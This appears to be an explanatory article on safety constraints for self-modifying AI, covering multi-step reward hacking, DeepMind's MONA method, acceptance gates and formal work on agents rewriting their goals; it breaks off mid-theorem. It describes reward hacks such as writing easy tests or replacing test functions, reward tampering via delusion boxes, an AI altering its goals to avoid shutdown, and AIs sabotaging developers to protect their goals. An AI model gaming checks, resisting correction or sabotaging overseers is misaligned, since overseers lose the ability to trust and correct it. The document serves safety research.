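# Safety constraints on self-modifying AI systems: short-horizon training and limits on self-change

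## What is multi-step reward hacking, and where does self-modification come in?

Safety constraints on self-modifying AI systems are limits that developers place on how a system learns, what it may do, or how it may change itself. They are needed because many AI systems now influence the process that judges or shapes them. A coding agent may write the tests that will grade its own program, keep notes that steer its later work, or edit the software that runs it. These abilities help with the task, but they can also help the agent get a good score without doing it. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of safeguard. One changes the training so that the system gains nothing by setting up a high score in advance. The other restricts the system to permitted actions or self-modifications, or tests each change before accepting it. Explaining both requires some terms from reinforcement learning,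 the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores.

### Agents, steps and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts inside an *environment*, which is everything it interacts with. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, describes this interaction as a loop. At each step, the agent observes all or part of the environment, chooses an action, and receives a *reward*, a number for how good or bad the present state is. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. For a language model, the policy is in effect the model itself, whose *weights* (the billions of numbers inside it) determine how likely each output is, given the text so far. Training adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.

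An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Designers often add a *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards:

discounted return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward counts the same whenever it comes if the discount factor γ is 1. Lecture slides from LaBRI, a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux, call an agent myopic if its γ is 0, so that only the first reward counts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the textbook account of ordinary training, in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return over the whole episode.

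The running example comes from *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). An agent receives a small programming problem in plain English, such as deciding whether a triangle with three given side lengths is isosceles. In the first step, the agent writes ten tests, each consisting of an input and the right answer. A separate language model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. In the second step, the agent writes the program, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the program passes. The episode therefore has two steps, each with its own reward. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could take into account, so writing all ten tests is a single step, regardless of length.

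Ordinary training adds the two rewards together, so it credits a set of tests with both the tests' own score and the score the program gets afterwards.

### Hacks in one step and hacks in several

Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. It comes from a gap between what the designer wants and what the reward measures. Many related terms exist, including specification gaming and reward gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys them and sorts the behaviour by what the agent exploits. In mild cases, the agent pads its answers because the scoring favours length. In more serious cases, it fakes its reasoning or exploits a judge's blind spots. In the most serious cases, it rewrites the tests or tampers with the tools used to check its work.

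The most important distinction here, between single-step and multi-step reward hacks, is independent of that scale. In a *single-step* reward hack, one undesired action is itself highly rewarded. A chatbot does this when it agrees with a user's mistaken belief because raters like agreement. So does an agent in the triangle example if its program contains a list of the test inputs and returns the stored answer for each. The agent didn't have to prepare for this in the earlier step.

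In a *multi-step* reward hack the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and gets a high return, and at least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that return while neither suffices alone. Suppose the agent writes ten tests about triangles that all happen to be isosceles: sides 3, 3 and 5, then 2, 2 and 3, and so on. Every test is valid and every expected answer, "true", is correct, so the judge gives full marks. The agent then submits a one-line program that answers "true" to everything, and it passes all ten. Take away either half and the trick fails. The one-line program would fail a varied set of tests, and the easy tests earn no more in the first step than good ones would. (The same example with numbers comes later, where the mathematics needs it.)

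Farquhar and colleagues give three reasons why multi-step reward hacking is harder for an overseer to detect than single-step reward hacking. One is the number of possible action sequences. An agent with ten options at each step has ten possible single actions but 100,000 possible sequences of five, and the overseer would have to know which sequences are bad.

Early steps can also spoil the evaluation of later ones. In the case of the one-line program, the agent wrote the tests, so the test results that should expose the program are worthless.

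The most important reason, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is that a sequence of actions can carry the agent into situations that no person has seen. They cite the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good strategy. When the reward is only an approximation, a baffling strategy with a high score might be a discovery, or it might have led to situations where the score is no longer meaningful. The overseer may be unable to tell which, or may not even notice that there is something to check.

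*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives limited support to the idea that longer coding tasks make AI agents harder to oversee. It set agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests, yet the gap between visible and hidden pass rates widened with program size. The 90th percentile of that gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since a program whose parts do not work together may just be a bad program, and weaker models had larger gaps. Program length also explains only about a fifth of the variation. The safer reading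 is that a good visible score is less informative to an overseer as the task gets longer.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of twenty very long software tasks, provides evidence closer to the definition. In 1,300 audited attempts, the agents submitted 132 deliberate bypasses of the checks, about one in ten, with rates from zero to 26% depending on the model. Several of the attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so long hacks can be detected. But before release, its maintainers had used adversarial agents to look for holes and had built defences for each task.

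### Why patching depends on noticing

Developers deal with most reward hacking today by looking for holes and closing them. *SimHack* (2026) describes the usual routine as a loop in which developers find hacks in the model's attempts, intervene, then watch for new ones. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical list of measures for a coding model. The model's developers ran each submission in a separate environment so that changes to the model's workspace could not affect the grader. They also removed files that might reveal the solution and gave zero reward to submissions that a second model judged to be hacks.

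Patching works well when the detector has access to everything that matters. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced a small arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and also return the test function that checks its answer. The game resembles the triangle example but takes only one step. Penalizing detected hacks let the model's true performance recover and keep improving. However, every remedy in the study required some access to the true reward or some knowledge of whether an attempt was a hack.

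Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran the same game with a detector that flagged every attempt in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, and nothing else. With a penalty on flagged attempts, the model stopped doing that entirely. Instead, it more often deleted the rule that each number may appear only once, which rose from 1.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning to about 26%. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference. A developer watching the detector would have seen no flagged attempts and might have concluded that the model had stopped reward hacking.

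Ward and colleagues put the blind spot there on purpose, so their result cannot show how common blind spots are. Developers' experience is better evidence of that. During work on the language model described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an automated search found many exploit paths that the developers had not observed in training and that their clean-up procedures did not cover. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) documents cases in which the submitted code contained a hack that the reasoning omitted or presented as legitimate.

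Farquhar and colleagues identify four assumptions behind patching. The designers must notice the hack, devise a fix that does not break the agent, be able to switch the agent off and replace it, and do all of this before serious damage occurs. They think these assumptions are reasonable for the systems of early 2025 but doubtful for much more capable ones. Multi-step reward hacking makes the first assumption the least secure, so both families of safeguard are meant to provide some protection before anyone has recognised a particular hack.

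### Two families of safeguard

Short-horizon training stops rewarding a preparatory step for the payoff it later produces. Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It adjusts each action using only that action's own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it led to. In the triangle example, the tests would be rewarded only through the judge's score, so easy tests would earn nothing extra when the program passed them. Other research tries to expand the range of strategies that people can evaluate, while MONA tries to train agents without rewarding them for going outside that range. MONA does not address single-step hacks. A blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, states the two assumptions behind the method, which are that single actions are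 easier to evaluate than long sequences and that hacks confined to one action are usually less dangerous.

Constraints and acceptance tests limit what a system may do or become. An engineer might let an agent manage a data centre freely within a safe range of settings, or stop a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. For a system that edits itself, the limits apply to its edits. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt for each self-modification includes an instruction not to touch tests or evaluation infrastructure. Enforcing that instruction takes file permissions or a check on the finished edit, such as an *acceptance gate*. The *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lets an agent write new behavioural rules for itself, but a rule persists only if it passes an evidence test, which replays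 at most five past sessions. With so few replays, a narrow pass can be luck. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that tighter restrictions on training updates suppressed hacking more strongly but may hold back learning. Farquhar and colleagues also object that, outside well-understood settings, there are usually so many ways to bring about a given result that a safe boundary is hard to draw.

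### Four things called self-modification

Writers use "self-modification" for at least four different things, and neither family covers them all equally well.

**Training that changes the weights.** *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model's weights plus a *scaffold*, the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. In training, a learning algorithm changes the weights. The agent does not choose the changes, but its behaviour supplies the data. MONA works at this stage, by changing which rewards the algorithm uses. A gate can also help if developers test the new weights before using them, though there is little to inspect directly. *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that a reviewer can read and reverse a change to an agent's written description of itself, whereas a change to the weights alters whatever interprets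 that description.

**Tampering with the reward or the evaluation.** *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *reward tampering* only for improper influence on the reward process itself, not for gaming a badly chosen reward. An agent can alter the function that computes the reward, or it can alter the information that reaches the function, for example by blocking a camera. This counts as modifying *itself* only if one regards the reward process as part of the agent, as people often do. The easy triangle tests are a borderline case because the agent was allowed to write the tests, but in doing so it shaped the function that graded its next step. MONA removes the training incentive to tamper in one step and collect the reward in a later one, but it does not help when a single action does both. A permitted set can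 put graders and sensors out of the agent's reach, but not in the triangle example, where the agent's task is to write the tests.

**Editing its own code, prompts or memory** changes an agent's scaffold but not its weights. Ren and colleagues note that such edits are typically faster and easier to reverse than training. MONA constrains them less effectively. During training, the overseer can judge an edit like any other action, but an agent in use may keep editing after the last training reward. Feedback loops can also produce reward hacking within a single working session, without any change to the weights. Permitted sets and acceptance gates are the main safeguards against harmful edits of this kind, which account for most of the known failures outside the laboratory, discussed later.

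**Changing the rule by which changes are accepted.** The purest case is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward, and it can rewrite any part of itself, including the component that searches for proofs. The proof does not protect the designers if the reward differs even slightly from what they wanted. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, propose a gate with two conditions: an edit must preserve or improve performance, and it must leave the system able to learn from later correction. They add that neither condition helps much if the agent can loosen or delete the gate. Either something outside the agent's reach must enforce the gate, or the gate must apply the same conditions to changes in itself. MONA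 can withhold the training reward for weakening a gate now and benefiting later, provided that the overseer does not approve of the weakening, but it cannot keep the gate in place after training.

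## Would an agent choose to change its own goals?

A system that can rewrite itself could also rewrite its own goals. Whether it would choose to depends on how it evaluates the future. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent will normally protect its goals, because a later self that shares them is more likely to achieve them. Later mathematical work supports his argument for one kind of agent and contradicts it for others.

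### The Simpleton Gambit and the delusion box

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents that can modify their own code. Their agents closely resemble AIXI, an idealised learner that has unlimited computing power and considers every computable explanation of what it observes. One agent pursues reward, another a fixed goal, a third correct predictions and a fourth new knowledge.

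Orseau and Ring devised the Simpleton Gambit to discuss how such agents would treat themselves. The agent is offered an extremely high reward, more than it could get any other way, but to collect it, the agent must make itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. The Alignment Forum's entry *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility accepts because no other option scores higher. If the agent has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer correct the mistake.

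The companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, adds a *delusion box*, a program that the agent can write and place between the world and its own senses. Once the reward-seeking agent is confident enough that the box exists, it sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r). For example, an agent that expects half the maximum reward without the box will use it by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, since it learns nothing from observations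 that it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code too. In a simplified case where the agent can only stay as it is or become a simpleton, they found that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The box gives the agent full reward as long as its code is intact, so the agent only needs to protect its code.

### Three ways to judge a new goal

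*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed more precisely which agents would rewrite their goals. In the paper's model, the agent can change itself in any way at any step. Each time, it chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have from the next step on. A *utility function* scores how well things are going at each step, from 0 to 1, and an ordinary reward is a special case.

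Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as though changing that function would not affect them. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account how changing it would affect its later actions.

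Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Some invented numbers show how the three agents differ. Suppose ten games remain, the present objective gives one point per win, and the agent normally wins eight in ten. After the edit, every game scores a point whatever the result, so the agent has no reason to play well and wins only one.

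| Agent | Value of keeping the objective | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Refuses the edit |

The hedonistic agent counts the ten points that its later self will record. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing as before, so it expects eight wins either way, and any small convenience could lead it to make the edit. Only the realistic agent foresees the nine lost games and counts them as losses.

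Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always at its maximum is optimal in every situation. For an ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value, so an optimal plan may include a ruinous edit. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that are equally good by its original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent adopted a policy that led it to act worse in some situation it could reach, keeping its old policy would have had a higher value, so adopting the new one would not have been the best choice.

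The safe result assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each edit would do. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world don't depend on the edits, so the world never reacts to how the agent has changed. The result covers only the agent's utility function, not the information that reaches it. A realistic chess agent could still reprogram the board to show wins that never happened, much as Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box.

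This model does not cover ordinary training. Everitt and colleagues do not count learning from experience as self-modification, because the learning algorithm follows a single fixed rule for turning experience into behaviour. But they warn that an agent built to maximise its reward at each step, as in reinforcement learning, has the same incentive as the hedonistic agent to change its own utility function if it finds a way.

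### The cost of a guarded objective

A realistic agent protects its objective whether or not the objective is right. Suppose the chess agent's designers really wanted a patient sparring partner for beginners. They offer it a corrected objective, under which it would win only five of the ten games. The agent compares eight wins with five and refuses, for the same reason it refused the bug.

Everitt and colleagues accept this consequence and mention two more. If the agent's utility function changes as it learns what people value, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility.

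Their 2021 paper on reward tampering, with a partly different group of authors, looks for a way around the problem. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds, in which the agent's reward at each step is

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want a = 1 and b = −1, but the agent starts with the values swapped. The user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either value by stepping on a particular tile. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both values to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

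One remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. The agent uses its current reward function to score every future it considers. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world at step t and θₜ stands for the values of a and b at that step. At step k, an agent using current-reward-function optimisation maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ) instead. It no longer gains anything by setting both values to 1, because it does not use the new values to score its plans.

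What the agent does next depends on whether it anticipates that its reward function may change. If it does, like the realistic agent of the 2016 paper, it avoids the user and the tiles, keeps its mistaken reward function and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later decisions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended. In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, this second agent has no *control incentive* over its reward function, which means that influencing the function would not help it achieve its objective. This holds if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores states of the world rather than the reward function itself.

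The second agent closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016, whose failure to account for the effects of editing looked like a defect. Here the same failure makes the agent correctable. It is still a weakness, because the agent will not protect its reward function from accidents, and after a correction it may undo its own work by pushing away rocks it has just collected. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection from accidents matters more than the ability to make corrections.

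Some existing algorithms may already be correctable. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose actions a person or the environment can override. Some standard agents ignored the possibility of being overridden, so they had no reason to resist it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, which updates its estimates as if it will always take the action it rates best, tends to ignore overrides. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions it actually takes, may take overrides into account.

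Another approach is to have the agent treat its designers' true wishes as an unknown fact and their corrections as evidence about it. In the grid world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can if it knows the user is trustworthy. It no longer has a reason to resist correction as such, but it may forcibly interrogate people to get information. It will also ignore a correction it wrongly judges uninformative. The designer has to specify in advance how corrections relate to what people want.

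None of this stops the agent from feeding its reward function false inputs. To address this, Everitt and colleagues favour computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, an idea due to Bill Hibbard. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera still believes there is no diamond there. However, the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly.

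### Agents that are only nearly rational

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. Their agent may fall short of the best possible value by a small amount ε. If it cannot modify itself, its expected loss stays within ε whenever one looks. If it can, the expected loss from step t onwards may be as large as

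min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1−γ) is the most that any agent could earn.

The loss grows because of discounting. A loss of size δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ when valued from the first step. The agent can therefore accept an edit that will be disastrous later, as long as the discounted loss is no more than ε.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10. The possible loss is about 0.011 at step 2 and about 1.9 at step 51, and by step 67 the formula allows the agent to lose everything. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes within a factor of γ of this limit, so a better proof could not tighten the guarantee much. Heavier discounting makes the possible loss grow faster, and an agent that values only its next reward is indifferent to its later objective.

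Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect choice. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is off by up to ε = 0.01 at each step. Its loss can reach 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 with the same discount factor of 0.9. That is twenty times the initial loss of the agent that chooses imperfectly, but it does not grow, and the imperfect chooser's possible loss overtakes it at step 30. The mistaken agent never makes an edit that it judges to be bad, so the original error does not compound. Errors in its beliefs about the world do not compound either.

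These figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any edit it likes, that nobody corrects it, and that its errors have a fixed maximum size instead of varying at random. Someone who valued the future as the agent does would not mind the later losses because, discounted to the first step, they total at most ε. But designers often discount only to make the calculation manageable, and they would care a lot about how the agent behaves at step 67. Even small errors can therefore make an agent that edits itself freely much less safe than a rational one.

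### When others can see the objective

Even a perfectly rational agent may have good reason to change its goals if they affect how others treat it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, illustrate this with an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers grow afraid of it and consider switching it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, since the AI would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. This change serves its original goal, because it would make no paperclips if it were switched off.

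Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may sometimes have reason to change its utility function, rather than just act as the new one requires, because others reward the change itself. They list three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases: the change is beneficial according to the old utility function, the agent cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. The 2016 theorem excludes these cases by assuming that the world does not react to edits. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper notes the same exception. An agent whose reward function is visible may alter it to convince others that it will cooperate.

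This changes how the chess agent responds to correction. If the designers will switch it off before the next game unless it accepts the new objective, it compares five wins with none and accepts. How much the designers can rely on this depends on how well they can check its utility function. The AI in the story considers pretending to change, but decides against it because the programmers would probably catch it.

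The same reasoning applies to threats from anyone else. An agent might give itself a strong aversion to yielding to blackmail, so that nobody tries to blackmail it. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everything around it to have little need for such changes. AIs with many equally powerful rivals might give up nearly all of their original goals for whatever helps them survive.

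### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself will do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason, that being smarter helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI that wants to preserve its goals has reason not to improve itself. An improved AI would threaten its predecessor just as a superhuman AI would threaten people, because it might have different goals and be better at pursuing them. The realistic agent of the 2016 theorem avoids this problem only because it knows what each edit will do, which an AI retraining a neural network would not know.

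The AI could give its successor a copy of its own objective, but Salib sees two problems. First, if the objective rewards an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor would compete with the original. Second, the goals an AI learns in training may differ from the objective its designers wrote. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned reward for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys. When given twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor finds casting more efficient and comes to value that. To pass on its real goals, the AI would first have to find them among billions of weights, which human researchers cannot yet do.

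Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and *aligning* a successor, which means ensuring it has the intended goals. An AI that learns to align successors before it can improve itself could improve without pause. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks it most likely that an AI will first recognise the danger, then become able to improve itself, and finally solve alignment. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Progress would therefore level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could choose.

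Existing AIs may be unable to prevent better ones from being built. Developers can train new models whatever the current ones prefer, and they already use current models to help. Salib replies that AIs might coordinate to stop developers by corrupting data, planting bugs or producing misleading results. Salib presents this as a way AIs could save humanity from superintelligence, but the AIs would also be sabotaging human work to protect their own goals. Coordination may also be hard. Salib suggests that AIs could reveal their plans to each other by showing their code, but concedes that reading plans from code may be difficult, and the argument about successors relies on that same difficulty.

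A second objection is that many improvements hardly threaten an AI's goals. An AI could run on faster chips, learn more about the world, build narrow tools, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib answers that large gains in speed might still change its priorities, and that the safer improvements are less likely to transform its abilities. But a long series of modest gains could take an AI well beyond human level, and each gain might help it evaluate the next. Salib's case is therefore stronger for retraining than for other kinds of improvement.

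An AI that expects its developers to replace it also has less to lose from a risky change, because its goals may go unserved even if it doesn't change. The reluctance Salib describes applies to realistic agents. A hedonistic agent would welcome any change that led it to score itself more highly, and an ignorant agent would not foresee the conflict with its current goals.

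## Why does a short horizon block multi-step hacking?

The agents in the last section rewrite or protect their goals because of what will happen at later steps. Short-horizon training leaves those later steps out of what an agent optimizes, which also removes the incentive for a multi-step reward hack.

### Two training objectives

Write rᵢ for the reward that follows the agent's action at step i, in an episode of T steps. Ordinary RL adjusts that action to maximise the expected value of

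rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i) r_T

Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, rᵢ, which amounts to setting γ to 0. In MONA, that single reward has two parts:

rᵢ = rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ

The instantaneous reward, rᴵᵢ, is for what the action achieves at once. The approval reward, rᴬᵢ, is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. (How overseers arrive at that estimate is the subject of the next section.)

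In ordinary RL, later rewards reach earlier actions through *dynamic programming*, a way of solving a problem with many steps by starting from the end. At the last step, the best action is simply the one with the highest reward. One step earlier, an action is worth its own reward plus whatever the agent can get from the situation it leads to:

value of an action = its own reward + γ × value of the situation it leads to

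Repeating this back to the first step gives each opening action credit for everything it makes possible. Language model training doesn't use this exact calculation, because there are too many situations to list. Typically, the model attempts whole episodes, and the training algorithm makes each action more or less likely according to the return that followed. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as approximately solving the same problem. Training can reinforce a hack the model didn't plan. If the model happens to write easy tests in a few attempts, and those attempts score better, training will make easy tests more common.

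Myopic optimisation deletes the second term of the formula. The program's reward still trains the agent to write programs, but it no longer affects how the agent writes tests. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that the change removes the connection between future rewards and the current action.

Both methods can use the same scores, so the protection comes from how training assigns credit. Scoring every step does not by itself block multi-step hacking. Researchers call step-by-step scoring *process supervision*, which Lindner said now usually means rewarding individual steps but still optimising their sum. An agent trained that way learns to satisfy the judge at each step and also to prepare for the later payoff.

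In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of a chatbot's answers supply the reward. This training usually has a short horizon, because developers optimise one response at a time. Lindner called this "kind of MONA already". The length of the horizon matters more for agents that take many actions before anyone judges the result.

### The test-writing example in numbers

The agent in the earlier example writes ten tests and then a program to pass them. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the judge slightly prefers varied tests to easy ones and that varied tests are harder for the program to pass.

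| Strategy | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Weak tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary RL with no discounting adds the rewards from both steps, so it favours the weak tests (0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8) over the honest tests (0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5). The agent gives up 0.1 in the first step to gain 0.4 in the second. Myopic optimisation counts only the immediate reward at the first step, so it favours the honest tests (0.9) over the weak ones (0.8). At the second step, it trains the agent to write the best program it can for the existing tests.

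The myopic agent gets the lower total, 1.5, but its measured reward of 0.6 comes from tests that cover the problem. The other agent's 1.0 means only that a program passed tests designed to be easy.

In the actual experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the test-writing reward a tenth of the weight of the program's reward. Applying that weighting to the invented example gives totals of 0.69 for honest tests and 1.08 for weak ones. The sacrifice shrinks to 0.01 while the later gain stays at 0.4, so ordinary RL favors the hack more strongly. The myopic agent's choice stays the same because the weighting shrinks both of its first-step rewards by the same factor.

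### Why discounting is not enough

Since a discount factor of 0 blocks the hack, a low one might seem to do nearly as well. Under discounting, honest tests are worth 0.9 + 0.6γ and weak tests are worth 0.8 + 1.0γ. Honest tests come out ahead only if

0.1 > 0.4γ, that is, γ < 0.25

At exactly 0.25, both strategies are worth 1.05. Under the experiment's weighting, γ would have to be below 0.025.

More generally, suppose a hack lowers the reward now by c and raises the reward k steps later by g. Ordinary RL favours the hack whenever γᵏg is greater than c, which is true for any positive γ if g is large enough. With γ at 0.1, for example, ordinary RL again favours the weak tests if passing them all earns 2 instead of 1, since 0.8 + 0.2 is more than 0.9 + 0.06.

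If a designer limits every reward to between 0 and 1, all later steps together can add at most γ/(1 − γ) to the value of a first action, where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor below about 0.09 would then rule out every hack for which the agent must give up at least 0.1 in reward at the start. But if the agent must give up only 0.001, ruling out the hack would require a discount factor below about 0.001. If the agent gives up nothing, the hack could still increase its total discounted reward at any positive discount factor.

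As the discount factor γ is lowered, the agent's choice can change and then change back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small decision problem with two branches, where the agent takes the left branch if γ is very small or very large and the right branch if it is in between. A designer who reduced γ in stages could therefore make the agent's behaviour worse before improving it.

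A hard cutoff gives later rewards no weight, so their size doesn't matter. Even if the program's reward were a thousand times larger, a myopic agent would still be comparing 0.9 with 0.8 at the first step.

### When the first rewards tie

The example depends on the judge giving honest tests a slightly higher score. Suppose instead that the judge checks only whether the tests are correct and gives both kinds 0.9. Ordinary RL now favours weak tests, which earn a total of 1.9 against 1.5, and would do so at any positive discount factor. The myopic learner gets the same reward for both kinds, so training pushes it neither towards weak tests nor away from them, and which kind it writes depends on its starting habits.

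Lindner expected a model to start out writing reasonable tests and to keep doing so unless something pushed it to change. Filan objected that trivial tests are the shortest and in some ways the simplest to write. Lindner conceded that a model might come to write trivial tests if something in the training rewarded simplicity, and gave a different reason for the experiment's success. The model that judged the tests was instructed to check correctness, but it probably also favoured more thorough tests. Lindner's team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

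The experiment therefore provides little evidence about true ties. Lindner argued that ties should be rare, because a human overseer would usually find the preparation for a hack a bit odd and mark it down, even without knowing what it was for. Farquhar and colleagues add that opaque strategies will probably have extra drawbacks, which would break the tie against them. That seems plausible for elaborate schemes but less convincing for easy tests, which take less effort than good ones. MONA works much better if the overseer at least slightly prefers the honest alternative, though the overseer does not need to recognise a hack.

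### Drawing the incentives

To extend the argument beyond this one example, Farquhar and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, which show what an agent can affect and what it gains from. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are *utility* nodes, whose sum the agent tries to maximise, and the rest describe the world. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

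Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

posts → opinions → clicks

The system may therefore gain by changing the user's opinions, for example by stirring up emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*, here shortened to control incentive. To define it, they imagine that the agent could choose an action d for its effect on one variable X, while everything else stayed as it would be under the agent's normal choice. The agent has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some such d would change its expected utility:

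E[U given X as d would make it] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the decision cannot influence utility by way of X. They also showed that whenever such a path exists, one can choose numbers for the diagram that produce the incentive.

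If the diagram has no path, there is no control incentive, whatever the numbers are, but a path means only that there might be one. If the program in the test-writing example always earned 0.6, the agent would gain nothing from weak tests, even though the path would still be on the diagram.

### The theorem and its proof

Farquhar and colleagues apply this criterion to one action at a time. Let aᵢ be the action at step i and sᵢ the state of the world that it leads to. Their theorem is that, when choosing aᵢ:

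- an agent under ordinary RL has a control incentive over the present and all later states and rewards, sᵢ to s_T and rᵢ to r_T;
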